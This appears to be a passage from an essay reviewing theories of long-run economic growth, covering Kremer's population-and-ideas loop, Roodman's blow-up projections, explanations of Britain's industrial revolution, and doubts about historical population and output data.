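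He divided the series into 37 intervals and regressed the growth rate in each on the population at its start. Each additional billion people went with an extra 0.524 percentage points of annual growth, with a standard error of 0.026. The slope would be zero if technology had advanced independently of population. The constant term was close to zero, as the theory requires. The slope stayed between 0.50 and 0.55 when he dropped everything before 200 BC, when he gave longer intervals more weight, and when he did both. Two of three other historians' population series gave slopes of about 0.5, and the third, with only five observations, gave 0.8. When he estimated the power of population to which growth is proportional, instead of assuming it was 1, he got values between 0.9 and 1.4, which is consistent with a hyperbola.

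The fit depends heavily on the twentieth century, when both population and its growth were largest. If population had followed the fitted slope exactly from the year 1, when there were 170 million people, the blow-up would have come around 1120. Growth was below the fitted line in ten of the thirteen intervals between the year 1 and 1700, including those with the Mongol invasions, the Black Death and the Thirty Years' War. In a feedback loop like this, small early shortfalls delay the takeoff by centuries. The doomsday formula puts the blow-up as late as 2026 partly because it gives a population of only 95 million for the year 1.

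It is also hard to tell whether large populations caused fast growth. Population today is the result of past growth, so the two will appear together if growth speeds up for any reason. Advances in technology might, for instance, have sped up further advances regardless of population. Kremer calculates that if *ψ* were zero, *φ* would have to be about 4 to match the population record, and every doubling of technology would then make technological progress eight times as fast. Technology roughly doubled after the Second World War, but growth in income per person didn't accelerate nearly that much. He concludes that *φ* can't be above 1 and that invention must rise at least roughly in proportion to population.

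This rules out one simple rival explanation, but not a series of separate causes that each raised the pace of invention. Kremer grants that particular events might explain the record, but defends his model as the simpler explanation. His tests are ambiguous about the industrial revolution. He found no break around 1800 in the full series, but could find one if he ended the data in 1960. He thinks it plausible that people became more inventive around 1800.

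### Regions that the rising seas isolated

Separating the effect of population size from the effect of time would require several worlds that started with the same technology but different populations. The end of the last ice age created something close to that. Around 10,000 BC the ice caps melted and the sea covered the land bridges, leaving the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and small Flinders Island almost without contact with the Old World or each other. If each region began with the same population density, the larger ones had more inventors and should have advanced faster. Kremer compared the regions as they were around 1500, just after Columbus restored contact.

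| Region | Land, million km² | People around 1500 | People per km² | The model's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 1,200–5,000 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0007 | none | 0 | – |

The technological ranking follows the order of land area. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, which had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. Mainland Australians were hunter-gatherers. The Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang, the spear-thrower and stone tools with handles, and they had lost the ability to make bone tools. According to Kremer, they probably invented a crude boat about 4,000 years ago, which fits badly with Diamond's statement that they lost their boats because of isolation. The last inhabitants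 of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If technology were unrelated to population, the chance of this order would be 1 in 24 for the four regions that stayed inhabited, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

Ancient Britain is a smaller example. The sea separated Britain from the continent around 5500 BC, and it fell behind. Immigrants brought farming around 4000 BC and metalworking around 2300 BC.

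The ranking is good evidence that isolation in small groups holds technology back, but weaker evidence for the exact equation, because the regions differed in more than the number of inventors. A larger landmass also has more climates and more species that people can domesticate.

A second difficulty, shown in the last column, is that the model's result for the Americas is six times too low. Kremer chose the strength of the loop to match the Old World's density, and with that value the model correctly gives almost no increase in Australia and Tasmania. He reduces the gap for the Americas by assuming a larger starting population and treating sub-Saharan Africa as a separate region.

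He needs each billion people to add 3.35 percentage points of growth, more than six times the slope in his regression. At that value, the Old World's population would have been growing by 1.4 percent a year in 1500, when world population was actually growing by about 0.25 percent, and it would have become infinite in the 1570s. The regions support the direction of the effect, but the same parameter values cannot fit both the isolated regions and the world as a whole.

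### From the loop to modern growth

The simple loop increases population but never income per person, because it assumes that population adjusts to technology at once. Kremer drops this assumption in the second half of his paper. Population can grow faster only if more children are born or survive, which in a poor society requires a somewhat higher income. So as technology improves faster, income has to rise slowly for population growth to keep up. Eventually technology improves faster than population can grow, and income per person takes off. Kremer then assumes, from evidence on fertility, that people above a certain income have fewer children. Population growth falls, and more of the gain from each improvement in technology goes into living standards.

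This account uses the same loop to explain both the long stagnation and its end, but it assumes the fall in fertility. Oded Galor and David Weil, in *Population, Technology, and Growth* (2000), derive that fall from what parents want. Parents in their model care about how many children they have and how capable those children are, and schooling takes time that could have gone into raising another child. While technology changes slowly, skills learned from one's parents stay useful, so schooling is not worth the time it takes, and parents use any gain in income to have more children.

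Larger populations, however, make technology change faster. At some point skills become outdated within a lifetime, and schooling becomes worthwhile. Educated people then speed up invention further, which raises the return to schooling. At first incomes rise enough for parents to afford both more children and more schooling. Later the higher return to schooling outweighs the effect of higher incomes, and parents have fewer children and educate each for longer. The shift from stagnation to growth needs no outside push, because slow population growth eventually makes technology change fast enough for schooling to be worthwhile. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, calls this perhaps the most comprehensive theory of its kind.

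*Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones 1999, published in a journal in 2001) uses a similar model and Kremer's population figures to simulate the world from 25,000 BC in 25-year steps. The model generates population as well as income.

In answer to the question in his title, Jones argues that the loop of people and ideas keeps pushing the economy towards a takeoff. But in his simulations, arguably the most important factor in the transition was a rise in the share of output that goes to inventors, for instance because property rights improved. Jones assumes this rise and does not explain it within the model, so the loop alone does not produce the historical timing of the takeoff.

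The general equation above shows how the industrial revolution could be inevitable while its date remained largely open. Growth accelerates whenever *ψ* is greater than *β*(1 − *φ*). With *φ* at 0.5, as Jones sets it, and *β* at one third, invention only has to rise faster than the sixth root of population, which is a very mild condition. The waiting time, however, is inversely proportional to *g* in the simple version, just as the wait in the TAP equation is inversely proportional to the chance that a combination succeeds.

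### Growth with random shocks

Plagues and wars moved population far off Kremer's line. Such shocks also affect later growth, as he notes, because a plague in 1350 means fewer inventors in 1400 and a later takeoff. But his regressions simply add a random error to the growth of each interval, however long, and so miss how shocks within an interval build on one another. David Roodman, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, built a version in which shocks strike at every moment and feed into all later growth. He applied it to world output, since a richer society can also put more resources into research. In simplified form,

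growth rate of *Y* = *s* × *Y*^*B* + *δ* + random shock,

where *Y* is world output. The term with *B* is the loop, *δ* allows knowledge and equipment to decay, and *s* sets the overall pace. If *B* is zero, growth is exponential on average. If it is positive, growth speeds up as the economy expands, and the economy can blow up.

Roodman's preferred series starts in 10,000 BC with 4 million people producing 400 dollars each and ends in 2019 with output of 73.6 trillion dollars, in 1990 prices. The equation gives the probability of each output given the one before it, and he chose the parameter values that made the whole observed series most probable. The estimate of *B* is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each fourfold increase in output roughly doubles the growth rate. A constant growth rate, which would require *B* to be zero, is clearly inconsistent with the data.

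He then ran the fitted equation thousands of times from the same starting point. One of the first twenty simulated histories blows up by 3000 BC, while others still haven't by AD 5000. The median blow-up year is 1527. The range is so wide because the effects of early luck accumulate, so the timing of Britain's industrial revolution in the eighteenth century could well have been partly chance.

Roodman tested how unusual the industrial revolution was by fitting the equation to the data up to 1700 only and simulating the next 120 years many times. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 percent of the runs. When he repeated the test for later dates, each time using only earlier data, output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile. One such result might be chance, but three in a row suggest that growth in the nineteenth century broke with the earlier pattern. The four observations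 since 1990 are all low relative to the simulations. The loop captures the long acceleration, but it predicts too little growth for the takeoff and too much for recent decades.

If he starts the simulations from output in 2019, the median blow-up comes in 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way. If the equation is true, the probability that no blow-up ever comes is about 1 in 10^69. Infinite output is not a realistic expectation, but *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* derives a more concrete implication, an even chance that world output will be growing by at least 30 percent a year by 2043.

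The projected date is not very stable. When Roodman ended his series in 2000, the median blow-up was in 2031. Adding data through 2019 moved it to 2047. With an alternative set of historical estimates, also ending in 2000, it was in 2022, which has already passed. Extending the preferred series back a million years moves the date only to 2041, but takeoff no longer looks inevitable. Starting from 10,000 BC, the chance of never taking off is practically zero. In one of the million-year fits, it is 98 percent from the beginning of the series, because decay usually overwhelms a tiny economy. Roodman doubts that one set of parameter values can hold both before and after the evolution of language, so he prefers the shorter series.

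### After the demographic transition

Two explanations for the slow growth of recent decades differ over whether people or output make ideas. In Roodman's equation, output feeds back into technology. To show why this makes growth explosive, he imagines an economy with one unit each of labour, capital, education and technology, producing one unit of output. Doubling everything except technology doubles output, and doubling technology as well raises it to four. If people invest the same share of this larger output, each input then triples from two units to six, and output rises ninefold, from 4 to 36. The example assumes rapid population growth, since the labour force has to double and then triple. But the acceleration comes from technology, without which output would only double in each generation. Roodman points out that economists usually obtain steady growth by assuming that some important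 input grows at a fixed rate for reasons outside the model. He therefore regards the steadiness of the last two centuries as the real puzzle, and thinks it may be temporary.

In the models of Kremer and Jones, the number of people determines the pace of innovation, and slow recent growth is to be expected. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that such models, combined with the demographic transition, can account both for ten thousand years of acceleration and for about 150 years of steady growth in the leading economies. The number of inventors could grow faster and faster as long as more output led to more people, but the demographic transition broke that link. If ideas also get harder to find, so that *φ* is below 1, even steady progress requires a steadily growing population.

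Roodman reasonably objects that income per person in the United States kept growing at about the same rate even as population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s. That steady growth doesn't settle whether people and ideas multiplied each other, because American firms use ideas from the whole world, and the number of researchers can grow faster than population for as long as a rising share of people go into research.

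In the population-based models, slower population growth eventually means slower technological progress. In the general equation, with *φ* below 1, technology eventually grows at *ψ*/(1 − *φ*) times the growth rate of population. Kremer put that ratio at 2 by assuming that modern technology improves by 2 percent a year while population grows by 1 percent. At the current population growth of 0.83 percent, technological progress would tend towards about 1.7 percent a year. At the 0.5 percent that Statistics Times reports for 2046, it would tend towards 1 percent. The UN expects population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the 2080s, according to AP's *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion* (2024). After that, the formula gives no lasting growth in technology unless a rising share of people do research or something other than people, such as AI, does the inventing.

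## The view that the industrial revolution had particular causes

In Jones's simulations, the takeoff came when it did largely because he assumed that inventors began to receive a larger share of output. Many economic historians begin with changes of that kind, asking what was different about Britain or Europe in the centuries before 1800. If such changes caused the takeoff, then without them it might have come much later, somewhere else, or not at all.

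### High wages and cheap coal

The economic historian Robert Allen argues that the new machines came from Britain because they were profitable to use there. British wages were high compared with the price of equipment, and coal was cheap. Suppose a machine costs 100 shillings, lasts ten years and saves 30 days of work a year. At a wage of half a shilling a day, it saves 150 shillings over its life and is worth buying. At a quarter of a shilling a day, it saves only 75 shillings and the buyer loses money. Developing a machine can take years, and inventors have little reason to start where nobody would buy the result.

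Allen's best-known example is the spinning jenny, a hand-powered frame on which one person could spin several threads at once. He calculated that a jenny was profitable in Britain but not in France or India. He similarly argues that early steam engines wasted so much fuel that they were profitable mainly at coal mines, where fuel cost almost nothing. Demand from the mines gave engineers time to improve the engines until they were worth using where coal was expensive.

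This is a difficulty for the combinatorial theory, in which a new good lasts only if it is worth more than what it replaces. If Allen is right, a combination's chance of success depends on local prices, so the same combination can succeed in Lancashire but not in Bengal.

Critics question whether British labour was expensive. High daily wages do not make labour expensive if workers get more done in a day, and the English writer Arthur Young remarked in 1790 that labour was generally cheapest where it looked most expensive. Mokyr (2016), in *Science, Technology, and Knowledge*, calls the search for labour-saving inventions "alleged" and refers readers to a critique he wrote with Morgan Kelly and Cormac Ó Gráda. Moreover, many inventions of the period were new products, which did not obviously save labour.

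Crafts (1975), in *Industrial Revolution in England and France*, raises a theoretical objection from the economic historian Paul David. A firm that has already minimised its costs gets as much extra output from the last shilling it spends on labour as from the last shilling it spends on equipment. A shilling saved on either is equally valuable, so high wages give the firm no special reason to save labour. Allen's calculation partly avoids the objection because it tests only whether one particular machine is profitable at given prices.

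The French record is harder for him to explain. According to Crafts, French inventors came very close to anticipating the jenny at least twice in the 1740s and 1750s, so some people in France evidently thought it worth attempting. The coal argument also fits the later stages of industrialization better than the beginning, because steam took a long time to affect productivity significantly. Crafts (2014) examines this delay in *Industrialization*.

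### Useful knowledge

Joel Mokyr, who received half of the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics, gives more weight to what people knew and how they shared it. In his Nobel lecture, *The Past and Future of Innovation* (2025), he divides useful knowledge into propositional knowledge, which is knowing that something is true (for example, that air has weight), and prescriptive knowledge, which is knowing how to do something (such as build a pump). Science helps people improve techniques, and better techniques give scientists better instruments.

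The steam engine is one of his examples. Evangelista Torricelli discovered atmospheric pressure in 1643, Otto von Guericke built the first vacuum pump, and this work led to Denis Papin's model steam engine of 1707. In the nineteenth century, Joseph Jackson Lister corrected the blurring and false colours of earlier microscopes, which let biologists see bacteria clearly.

Mokyr says that this feedback may grow without limit. Whether it does depends on how many further discoveries each discovery leads to, on average, through new techniques. If the average is 0.9, one discovery produces 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or ten in all, and progress dies out. If it is 1.1, each round is larger than the last. A modest improvement in the conditions for research could therefore turn a temporary burst into lasting growth.

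Mokyr lists four such conditions: rewards for original thinkers and protection from punishment for their views; open competition between ideas; freedom to move to wherever one can work best; and a government that is neither too controlling nor too weak. He argues that Europe increasingly met these conditions between 1450 and 1750. He also describes an "Industrial Enlightenment", in which, as Econlib summarises it, scholars and practical businessmen shared an intellectual culture. The potter Josiah Wedgwood fits this description. Diamond recounts how Wedgwood developed better recipes through systematic, documented experiments that drew on science.

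Other leading figures fit it less well. George Stephenson, the railway pioneer, had no schooling and learned about engines by taking one apart in his spare time. The inventions that transformed cotton spinning were technically simple. Mokyr's theory can allow for these cases because his main claim is about why progress continued after the first inventions. According to the Nobel Prize's summary page, *Joel Mokyr* (2025), innovations can keep generating one another only if people have scientific explanations of why they work. Scientific American gives the example of steam engines, which engineers learned to improve systematically instead of by trial and error.

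Here he disagrees with Koppl and colleagues, who argue that tinkering was enough. His evidence is mostly well-chosen cases, which cannot show how far tinkering alone would have gone. His four conditions also held in much of Europe, so they explain Europe's lead over China better than Britain's lead over France.

### Secure property

Douglass North and Barry Weingast argue that the decisive change was political. Before England's revolution of 1688, a king short of money could seize property or refuse to repay his loans. Afterwards Parliament controlled taxation, and a king who broke his promises to creditors risked losing his revenue. Lenders came to trust the state, so it could borrow far more at lower interest. North and Weingast argue that private property became safer for the same reason, which made people more willing to invest in projects that would take years to pay off.

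The improvement in state borrowing is good evidence that lenders trusted the new regime, but it is weak evidence about inventors, and the spinning jenny came more than seventy years later. The Dutch had secure property and cheap credit before the English did, but they had no industrial revolution in that period.

Korea offers a cleaner comparison because its two halves shared a language, culture and technology until 1945. Since then, as Diamond notes, the South has moved far ahead in technology and income while the North has stagnated. This leaves little doubt that institutions can hold growth back. But South Korea grew largely by adopting methods that already existed elsewhere, so its success is better evidence about how countries catch up than about what caused the first takeoff.

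More recently, researchers have often stopped looking for a single cause. Mueller (2023), in *The Coevolution of Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, argues that institutions and culture shaped each other. He uses fitness landscapes, a tool from evolutionary biology that Kauffman helped formalize. Each possible set of laws is a point on a landscape, and its height represents how well those laws work. When people's beliefs change, some points rise and others fall, so laws that used to work well may stop working well. New laws then change which beliefs spread.

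Mueller counts the Western Church's marriage rules and the Republic of Letters, the network of scholars who corresponded across Europe, among the influences on modern growth. He concludes that the outcome was contingent and that nobody could have predicted it. He cites the economist Nathan Nunn, who observes that even careful studies of one historical cause often leave more than 97 percent of the variation between countries unexplained. Mueller's approach is probably more realistic than a single-cause theory, but it is harder to test because almost any history would fit it.

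### Earlier bursts of growth

Living standards and technology had risen together before the industrial revolution. Goldstone (2002), in *Efflorescences and economic growth in world history*, uses "efflorescence" for a period in which population, living standards, towns and technology all grow. His examples include medieval Europe, the Dutch Republic in its Golden Age and Qing China. Historians often describe China under the Song dynasty, which began in 960, in similar terms. Caprettini (2025), in *Nobel Prize in Economics*, writes that such periods never lasted more than a few generations before war, disease or natural disasters wiped out the gains. This claim is too strong for the Dutch Republic, which remained rich after its growth slowed.

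Song China shows how fragile an advance could be. Diamond describes a clock tower that the engineer Su Song completed for the emperor in 1094. Few other people ever saw it. In 1127 invaders took it apart and carried the pieces to their own capital, where they could not put it back together.

These episodes are hard to reconcile with the basic TAP equation. With a fixed chance of success and no losses, every step adds more goods than the last, so a burst can never fade. Koppl and colleagues could reply that the equation describes the whole world, and that the world's stock of goods kept growing while individual regions declined. This is plausible for inventions that had already spread, but not for Su Song's clock. Population growth can explain why a rise in income fades, but in Goldstone's cases technological progress had also sped up, and the equation does not explain why it slowed again.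 Roodman's random shocks can produce such reversals, but only by chance.

In Mokyr's theory, an efflorescence is a period in which each discovery led to slightly less than one more. This raises the question of why Britain's burst continued. Goldstone (2015), in *Why and where did modern economic growth begin?*, notes that innovation in Britain between 1700 and 1900 covered energy, materials, transport and the organization of work, not just a few goods such as cotton and iron. A broad advance is less likely to stop when one industry runs out of improvements. Goldstone regards the change around 1800 as sudden and contingent and, in a reply to a critic, rejects the assumption that such a large change must have been caused by equally large changes.

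### Whether anyone can say why England was first

Crafts doubts that the question "why was England first?" has an answer. His 1977 paper concentrates on two inventions that many historians consider decisive, James Hargreaves's spinning jenny and Richard Arkwright's water frame, a water-powered spinning machine. Measuring how much wages, science or property rights contributed would require many independent industrial revolutions, but there was only one first, and later countries could copy it. Historians therefore tend to assume that whatever was distinctive about England must have helped, although some of it may have been a hindrance.

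Crafts treats invention as an uncertain search, in which economic conditions and scientific knowledge affect only the chance of success. Suppose that each year Britain had a 2 percent chance of making the decisive inventions and France had a 3 percent chance. The probability that at least one of them would succeed within a century is over 99 percent, and Britain would still come first about four times in ten. Historians may therefore be able to explain why the revolution came in the eighteenth century but not why it came in England. Crafts compares the race to Walsall's 2–0 upset of Arsenal in football's 1932–33 FA Cup, which did not prove that Walsall was the better team.

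Luck can also reinforce itself, because one decisive invention makes others more likely. Britain's clear lead in 1790 therefore does not show that it had better prospects in 1740. Crafts supports his case with figures from the economist Walt Rostow.

| | France 1700 | France 1780 | Britain 1700 | Britain 1780 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population, millions | 19.2 | 25.6 | 6.9 | 9.0 |
| Foreign trade, £ million | 9 | 22 | 13 | 23 |
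| Iron output, thousand tons | 22 | 135 | 15 | 60 |
| Cotton use, million pounds | 0.5 | 11 | 1.1 | 7.4 |
| Industrial output (1700 = 100) | 100 | 454 | 100 | 197 |
| Income per head (1700 = 100) | 100 | 127 | 100 | 129 |

Income per head grew at almost the same rate in Britain and France, and French industry grew faster. But an index that starts at 100 for both countries doesn't show differences in level. In 1780 Britain used about 0.8 pounds of cotton per person and France about 0.4, and British foreign trade per person was three times as large. The new spinning machines were already in use, which may explain part of the difference in cotton. The figures make it hard to call France backward, but they do not show that the two countries had equal chances.

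*Explaining Technology* cites Crafts in support of treating technological progress as a matter of probability, but he agrees with its argument only in part. Koppl and colleagues call England's lead largely accidental, while Crafts says only that nobody has proved England had an advantage. He explicitly denies that the industrial revolution was pure luck, and in his account conditions change the odds. His 2014 overview still discusses explanations for Britain's lead and the advantages that helped it.

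### People, policy and the fixed parameters

Diamond argues that because the combinatorial theory treats the chances of success as fixed numbers, it implies that an inventor who gives up, an investor who takes a risk or a government that grants patents cannot change the outcome. He finds *Explaining Technology* inconsistent about institutions, because it plays down their importance in one place and elsewhere accepts that weak property rights held back innovation in medieval China.

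Diamond also thinks the theory cannot explain differences between places. In the year 1000, China had more technology and many more people than England, and so more possible combinations. In the eighteenth century, France had a larger population than Britain and science at least as good. Diamond favours explanations based on incentives. China's examination system drew ambitious people into the civil service. Britain honoured its inventors more than France did, and its patent system helped people with little schooling profit from their ideas. He quotes the historian David Landes's list of French inventions, including gas lighting and a spinning machine, that developed fastest abroad.

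Crafts had anticipated part of this argument. The conditions that help people adopt an invention may differ from those that help them invent something, and French industry later had to develop in wartime and against established British competitors. Its performance after 1790 is therefore poor evidence of what it might have achieved with an earlier start.

Diamond is more convincing when he distinguishes inventing something from bringing it to market. John Fitch ran a steamboat on the Delaware River for a summer but could not raise the money to continue, and Robert Fulton later succeeded. William Coley treated cancer patients in the 1890s with killed bacteria that provoked an immune response. Leading doctors rejected the method, and according to a researcher Diamond cites, their rejection set immunotherapy back by half a century.

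Both stories show that people and institutions affect timing. They are weaker evidence against inevitability, because steamboats and immunotherapy eventually arrived. The sociologist Robert Merton, whom Crafts discusses, found many discoveries that several people had made independently. If inventors are often replaceable, losing one usually delays an invention rather than preventing it.

### Whether bad institutions can only delay a takeoff

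Koppl and colleagues had given a similar answer in 2018. They argued that rulers who seize goods lower the chance of success, *P*, and so only delay the takeoff. They added that letting *P* rise and fall over time would complicate the model without changing the basic story.

That is true only under certain conditions. If *P* varies, the continuous form of the TAP equation is

*dM/dt* = *P*(*t*) × *S*(*M*),

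where *S*(*M*) is the number of plausible combinations of *M* goods. The takeoff comes when the sum of *P* over all past years reaches a fixed total. Suppose that this takes 1,800 years at the normal value of *P*. If rulers block all innovation in nine years out of ten, the takeoff still comes, after 18,000 years. But if *P* halves every century, its sum over all future time is worth only about 144 normal years, and the takeoff never comes, although *P* never reaches zero. For a takeoff to be certain, *P* must not shrink towards zero too quickly.

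Institutions matter even more if goods can be lost. In Steel and colleagues' example with a 1 percent loss rate, a society that starts with ten goods gains slightly more than it loses on average. If seizures halve the chance of every combination, average losses exceed gains until the society has about 127 goods. A lucky society might still pass that number, but most small ones would decline. Bad institutions can then prevent a takeoff, at least in an isolated region. The risk is smaller for the world as a whole, because goods that disappear in one place may survive in another.

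Even where the reply holds, differences in wages, knowledge or property rights would need only a modest effect on *P* to decide which country industrialized first. If a takeoff would come in 1800 after 1,800 years at the normal *P*, raising *P* by 20 percent would move it to 1500, and lowering *P* by 20 percent would delay it until 2250.

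## Whether growth was flat and then suddenly rose

Theorists of every school in this debate try to explain the same curve, a long plateau followed by a takeoff. The figures for most of the plateau are guesses, and some of the people who made them already had a growth curve in mind. From about 1800, the figures come increasingly from censuses and records of output.

### How much of the plateau is guesswork

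Most economists who need population figures for the ancient or medieval world take them, directly or through someone else's database, from the *Atlas of World Population History*, which Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978. McEvedy was a psychiatrist who wrote historical atlases for general readers. Kremer used the book for the period since 10,000 BC, and Maddison relied on it heavily for the years before 1500.

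*We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (Guinnane 2021) examines how the two men arrived at their figures. They admitted that they had occasionally "pulled the figures out of the sky." They gave early totals for Germany and north-west Africa, while acknowledging that there was almost no evidence for Germany before the late Middle Ages and none for north-west Africa before the nineteenth century. Their series for Burma starts in 400 BC, but their evidence was a count of houses from 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871.

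Where McEvedy and Jones lacked sources, they worked backwards from the first census, gave similar countries the same growth rate, or estimated how many people the economy could have fed. An economist who uses their figures to measure economic progress is therefore partly measuring their opinion of each economy. Guinnane also infers that they wanted their estimates to show population growing at a constant rate until the late Middle Ages. They defended a world total for the year 1 that was 100 million below the total for the year 1000 on the grounds that it "fits better on the sort of exponentially rising curve" they expected.

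The guess used for the world's population in the year 1 determines whether growth seems to have sped up or stopped afterward. If there were 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in the year 1 and 270 million in the year 1000, growth averaged 0.037 percent a year up to the year 1 and 0.046 percent over the next thousand years, a slight acceleration. If there were already 270 million people in the year 1, growth averaged 0.042 percent a year before that date and zero over the next thousand years.

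Estimates of total output also depend on an assumption about income per person. The economist Brad De Long estimated world output over the past million years by inferring income per person from the population growth rate, which gives a nearly constant income for most of history. Roodman's series similarly starts at 400 dollars per person. The early part of such a series is largely population multiplied by a nearly constant income, so it isn't independent evidence that incomes were flat.

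De Long's preferred series also includes a factor of four for improvements in the quality of goods since 1800. The economist Robin Hanson calls this factor "somewhat arbitrary" in a later draft, quoted in the mailing-list message *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*. Spread over two centuries, it adds about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth, all of it after the supposed break.

There is still a plateau even with these errors. If only 400,000 people were alive in 10,000 BC, a tenth of the usual figure, population growth from then until 1800 would have averaged 0.066 percent a year instead of 0.047, which is still tiny. The guesses do affect the shape of the curve within the plateau, especially whether growth was already speeding up, which is where the theories differ.

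### The English record

England has much better sources. *British Economic Growth, 1270–1870* (Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues, 2015) estimated output from the records of farming, industry and services. It found that income per person doubled between 1270 and 1700, an average growth rate of 0.16 percent a year. Their earlier working paper, *English Economic Growth*, put the rate at 0.20 percent, with the fastest growth during the Black Death crisis of the fourteenth century and after 1650. For Great Britain from 1700 to 1870, Broadberry and colleagues give 0.48 percent a year, which doubles income in about 144 years.

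Growth this slow also means that medieval people were less poor than historians used to think. Broadberry and colleagues work back from nineteenth-century incomes and conclude that late medieval living standards were well above bare subsistence. People ate a modest number of calories, but much of their food came from livestock and was costly to produce.

So English incomes were not flat before 1700, but some of the increase came from plague, which left more land for each survivor, rather than from technology. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025) separates the two effects. It starts from the Malthusian formula *y* = *A* / *L*^*β*, with the real wage in place of income and *L* as population. If productivity, *A*, stays the same, wages and population move along one line on a logarithmic chart, so any movement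 off the line is a change in productivity. The paper estimates the slope of the line from the Black Death. Comparing the 1340s with the 1360s gives a *β* of 0.70, which means that halving the population raises wages by about 62 percent.

Between 1300 and 1450 the English population halved and real wages rose steeply. Then the population recovered and wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. If productivity had improved much by then, wages would have been higher for the same number of people. During the seventeenth century population and wages began to rise together, breaking the earlier pattern in which wages fell as the population grew.

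The size of the later acceleration depends on the model. The table shows productivity growth per decade.

| Model | 1250 to about 1600 | About 1600 to 1800 | From about 1810 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour and land only | 0% | 4% | 19% |
| With capital | 0% | 3% | 16% |
| With capital, and land becoming less important after 1760 | 0% | 2% | 5% |

In the first two models, an extra worker lowers wages as much in 1850 as in 1350. England's population grew rapidly after 1760 and real wages still rose, which these models can explain only with very fast productivity growth. The third model allows for coal and steam, which made production depend less on land. An extra worker then lowers wages less, so less productivity growth is needed to explain the rise in wages.

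Bouscasse and colleagues prefer the third model, although they grant that the choice depends partly on how much detail one wants. Their preferred figure may not be the right one for a theory of invention. The steam engine was a new good, and a theory of new goods should explain everything that steam did, including the escape from the limits of land. By that standard, the rise in growth after 1800 was larger than a step from 2 to 5 percent a decade.

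In all versions, productivity growth starts in 1600, but the estimated rate differs. Marginal Revolution's *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021) quotes the first draft, which estimated growth of 4 percent a decade from 1600 to 1810. The 2023 draft estimated 3 percent a decade up to 1760 and 6 percent from 1770. The starting date is still uncertain, because the simplest model gives only a 60 percent probability that growth started before 1640. The statistical method looks for one break between 1550 and 1800 and assumes another around 1810, so a smooth acceleration would show up as two steps.

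The estimate of zero growth before 1600 also does not rule out slow progress. The preferred model's plausible range is −1 to +1 percent a decade. Kremer's world population figures imply 0.4 percent a decade between 1200 and 1500, well within that range.

An early start to growth is hard to explain by secure property, which North and Weingast trace to the revolution of 1688. In the simplest model, productivity rose by 34 percent between 1600 and 1680. It grew by 4.2 percent a decade from 1640 to 1680 and by 4.5 percent a decade from 1680 to 1810, so the revolution made little immediate difference. Printing, the Reformation and the growth of overseas trade fit the early date better, but so do many other sixteenth-century developments.

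### A slower industrial revolution

In the 1980s Crafts and the economic historian Knick Harley lowered the estimates of British growth during the industrial revolution. Bouscasse and colleagues explain that this implied Britain was richer in the mid-eighteenth century than economists had believed, so substantial growth must have happened earlier.

In an invented example, income in 1830 is known. If it had grown by 1 percent a year since 1760, it doubled over those seventy years. If it had grown by only 0.5 percent a year, it rose by 42 percent, so income in 1760 was about 42 percent higher than the 1 percent rate implies. Broadberry and his co-authors describe their own figure of 0.48 percent as broadly in line with the revised estimates.

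An economy can grow slowly even while it produces major inventions. The economic historian Anton Howes made this point in a comment on Garfinkel (2020), *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, an influential critique of the hyperbolic view. An invention's effect on total output depends on the size of the industry that uses it, so even a large advance in manufacturing adds little while most people work in farming. Total output can therefore accelerate long after the pace of invention does.

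Wages lagged too. Bouscasse and colleagues find that rapid population growth made real wages fall slightly between 1730 and 1800, even though productivity was rising. Historians may therefore date the start of growth to 1600 if they look at productivity, or to after 1800 if they look at builders' wages.

### Three readings of the long series

Von Foerster, Kremer and Roodman treat the whole history of growth as one hyperbola with some noise. Hanson (1998) proposed in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* that the economy grew at a constant rate for very long periods and occasionally moved to a much faster one. He fitted this model in two ways to De Long's series, with newer estimates for the earliest dates.

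| Growth mode | Simple sum: doubling time | Dominant from | Flexible version: doubling time | Dominant from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

In the simple sum, each mode is a separate part of the economy growing at its own constant rate. The newest part starts too small to notice and eventually dwarfs the rest. This version needs an extra mode with a doubling time of 58 years. Hanson found this mode hard to interpret, and it seems to be there only to make the industrial transition gradual enough.

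His preferred version lets the modes interact. If the old mode alone would produce *x* and the new one *y*, total output is

(*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*).

When *a* is 1, this is the simple sum. A larger *a* makes the switch sharper, and an *a* near zero makes it very slow. The estimate is 2.4 for the change from foraging to farming, which competed for the same land and labour. It is only 0.094 for the change to industry, which farming helped by freeing workers.

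With these values, world output grows by about 0.2 percent a year in 1600, 0.5 percent in 1700, 1.1 percent in 1800 and 2.5 percent in 1900. Hanson's modes therefore do not imply a sudden industrial revolution. In a later Overcoming Bias post, *Testing My Growth Model*, he also describes growth as accelerating from 1600 to 1900. Over those three centuries, his curve is hard to tell from a hyperbola. The two differ mainly in the long farming era, when the growth rate is constant in Hanson's model and slowly rises in the hyperbola.

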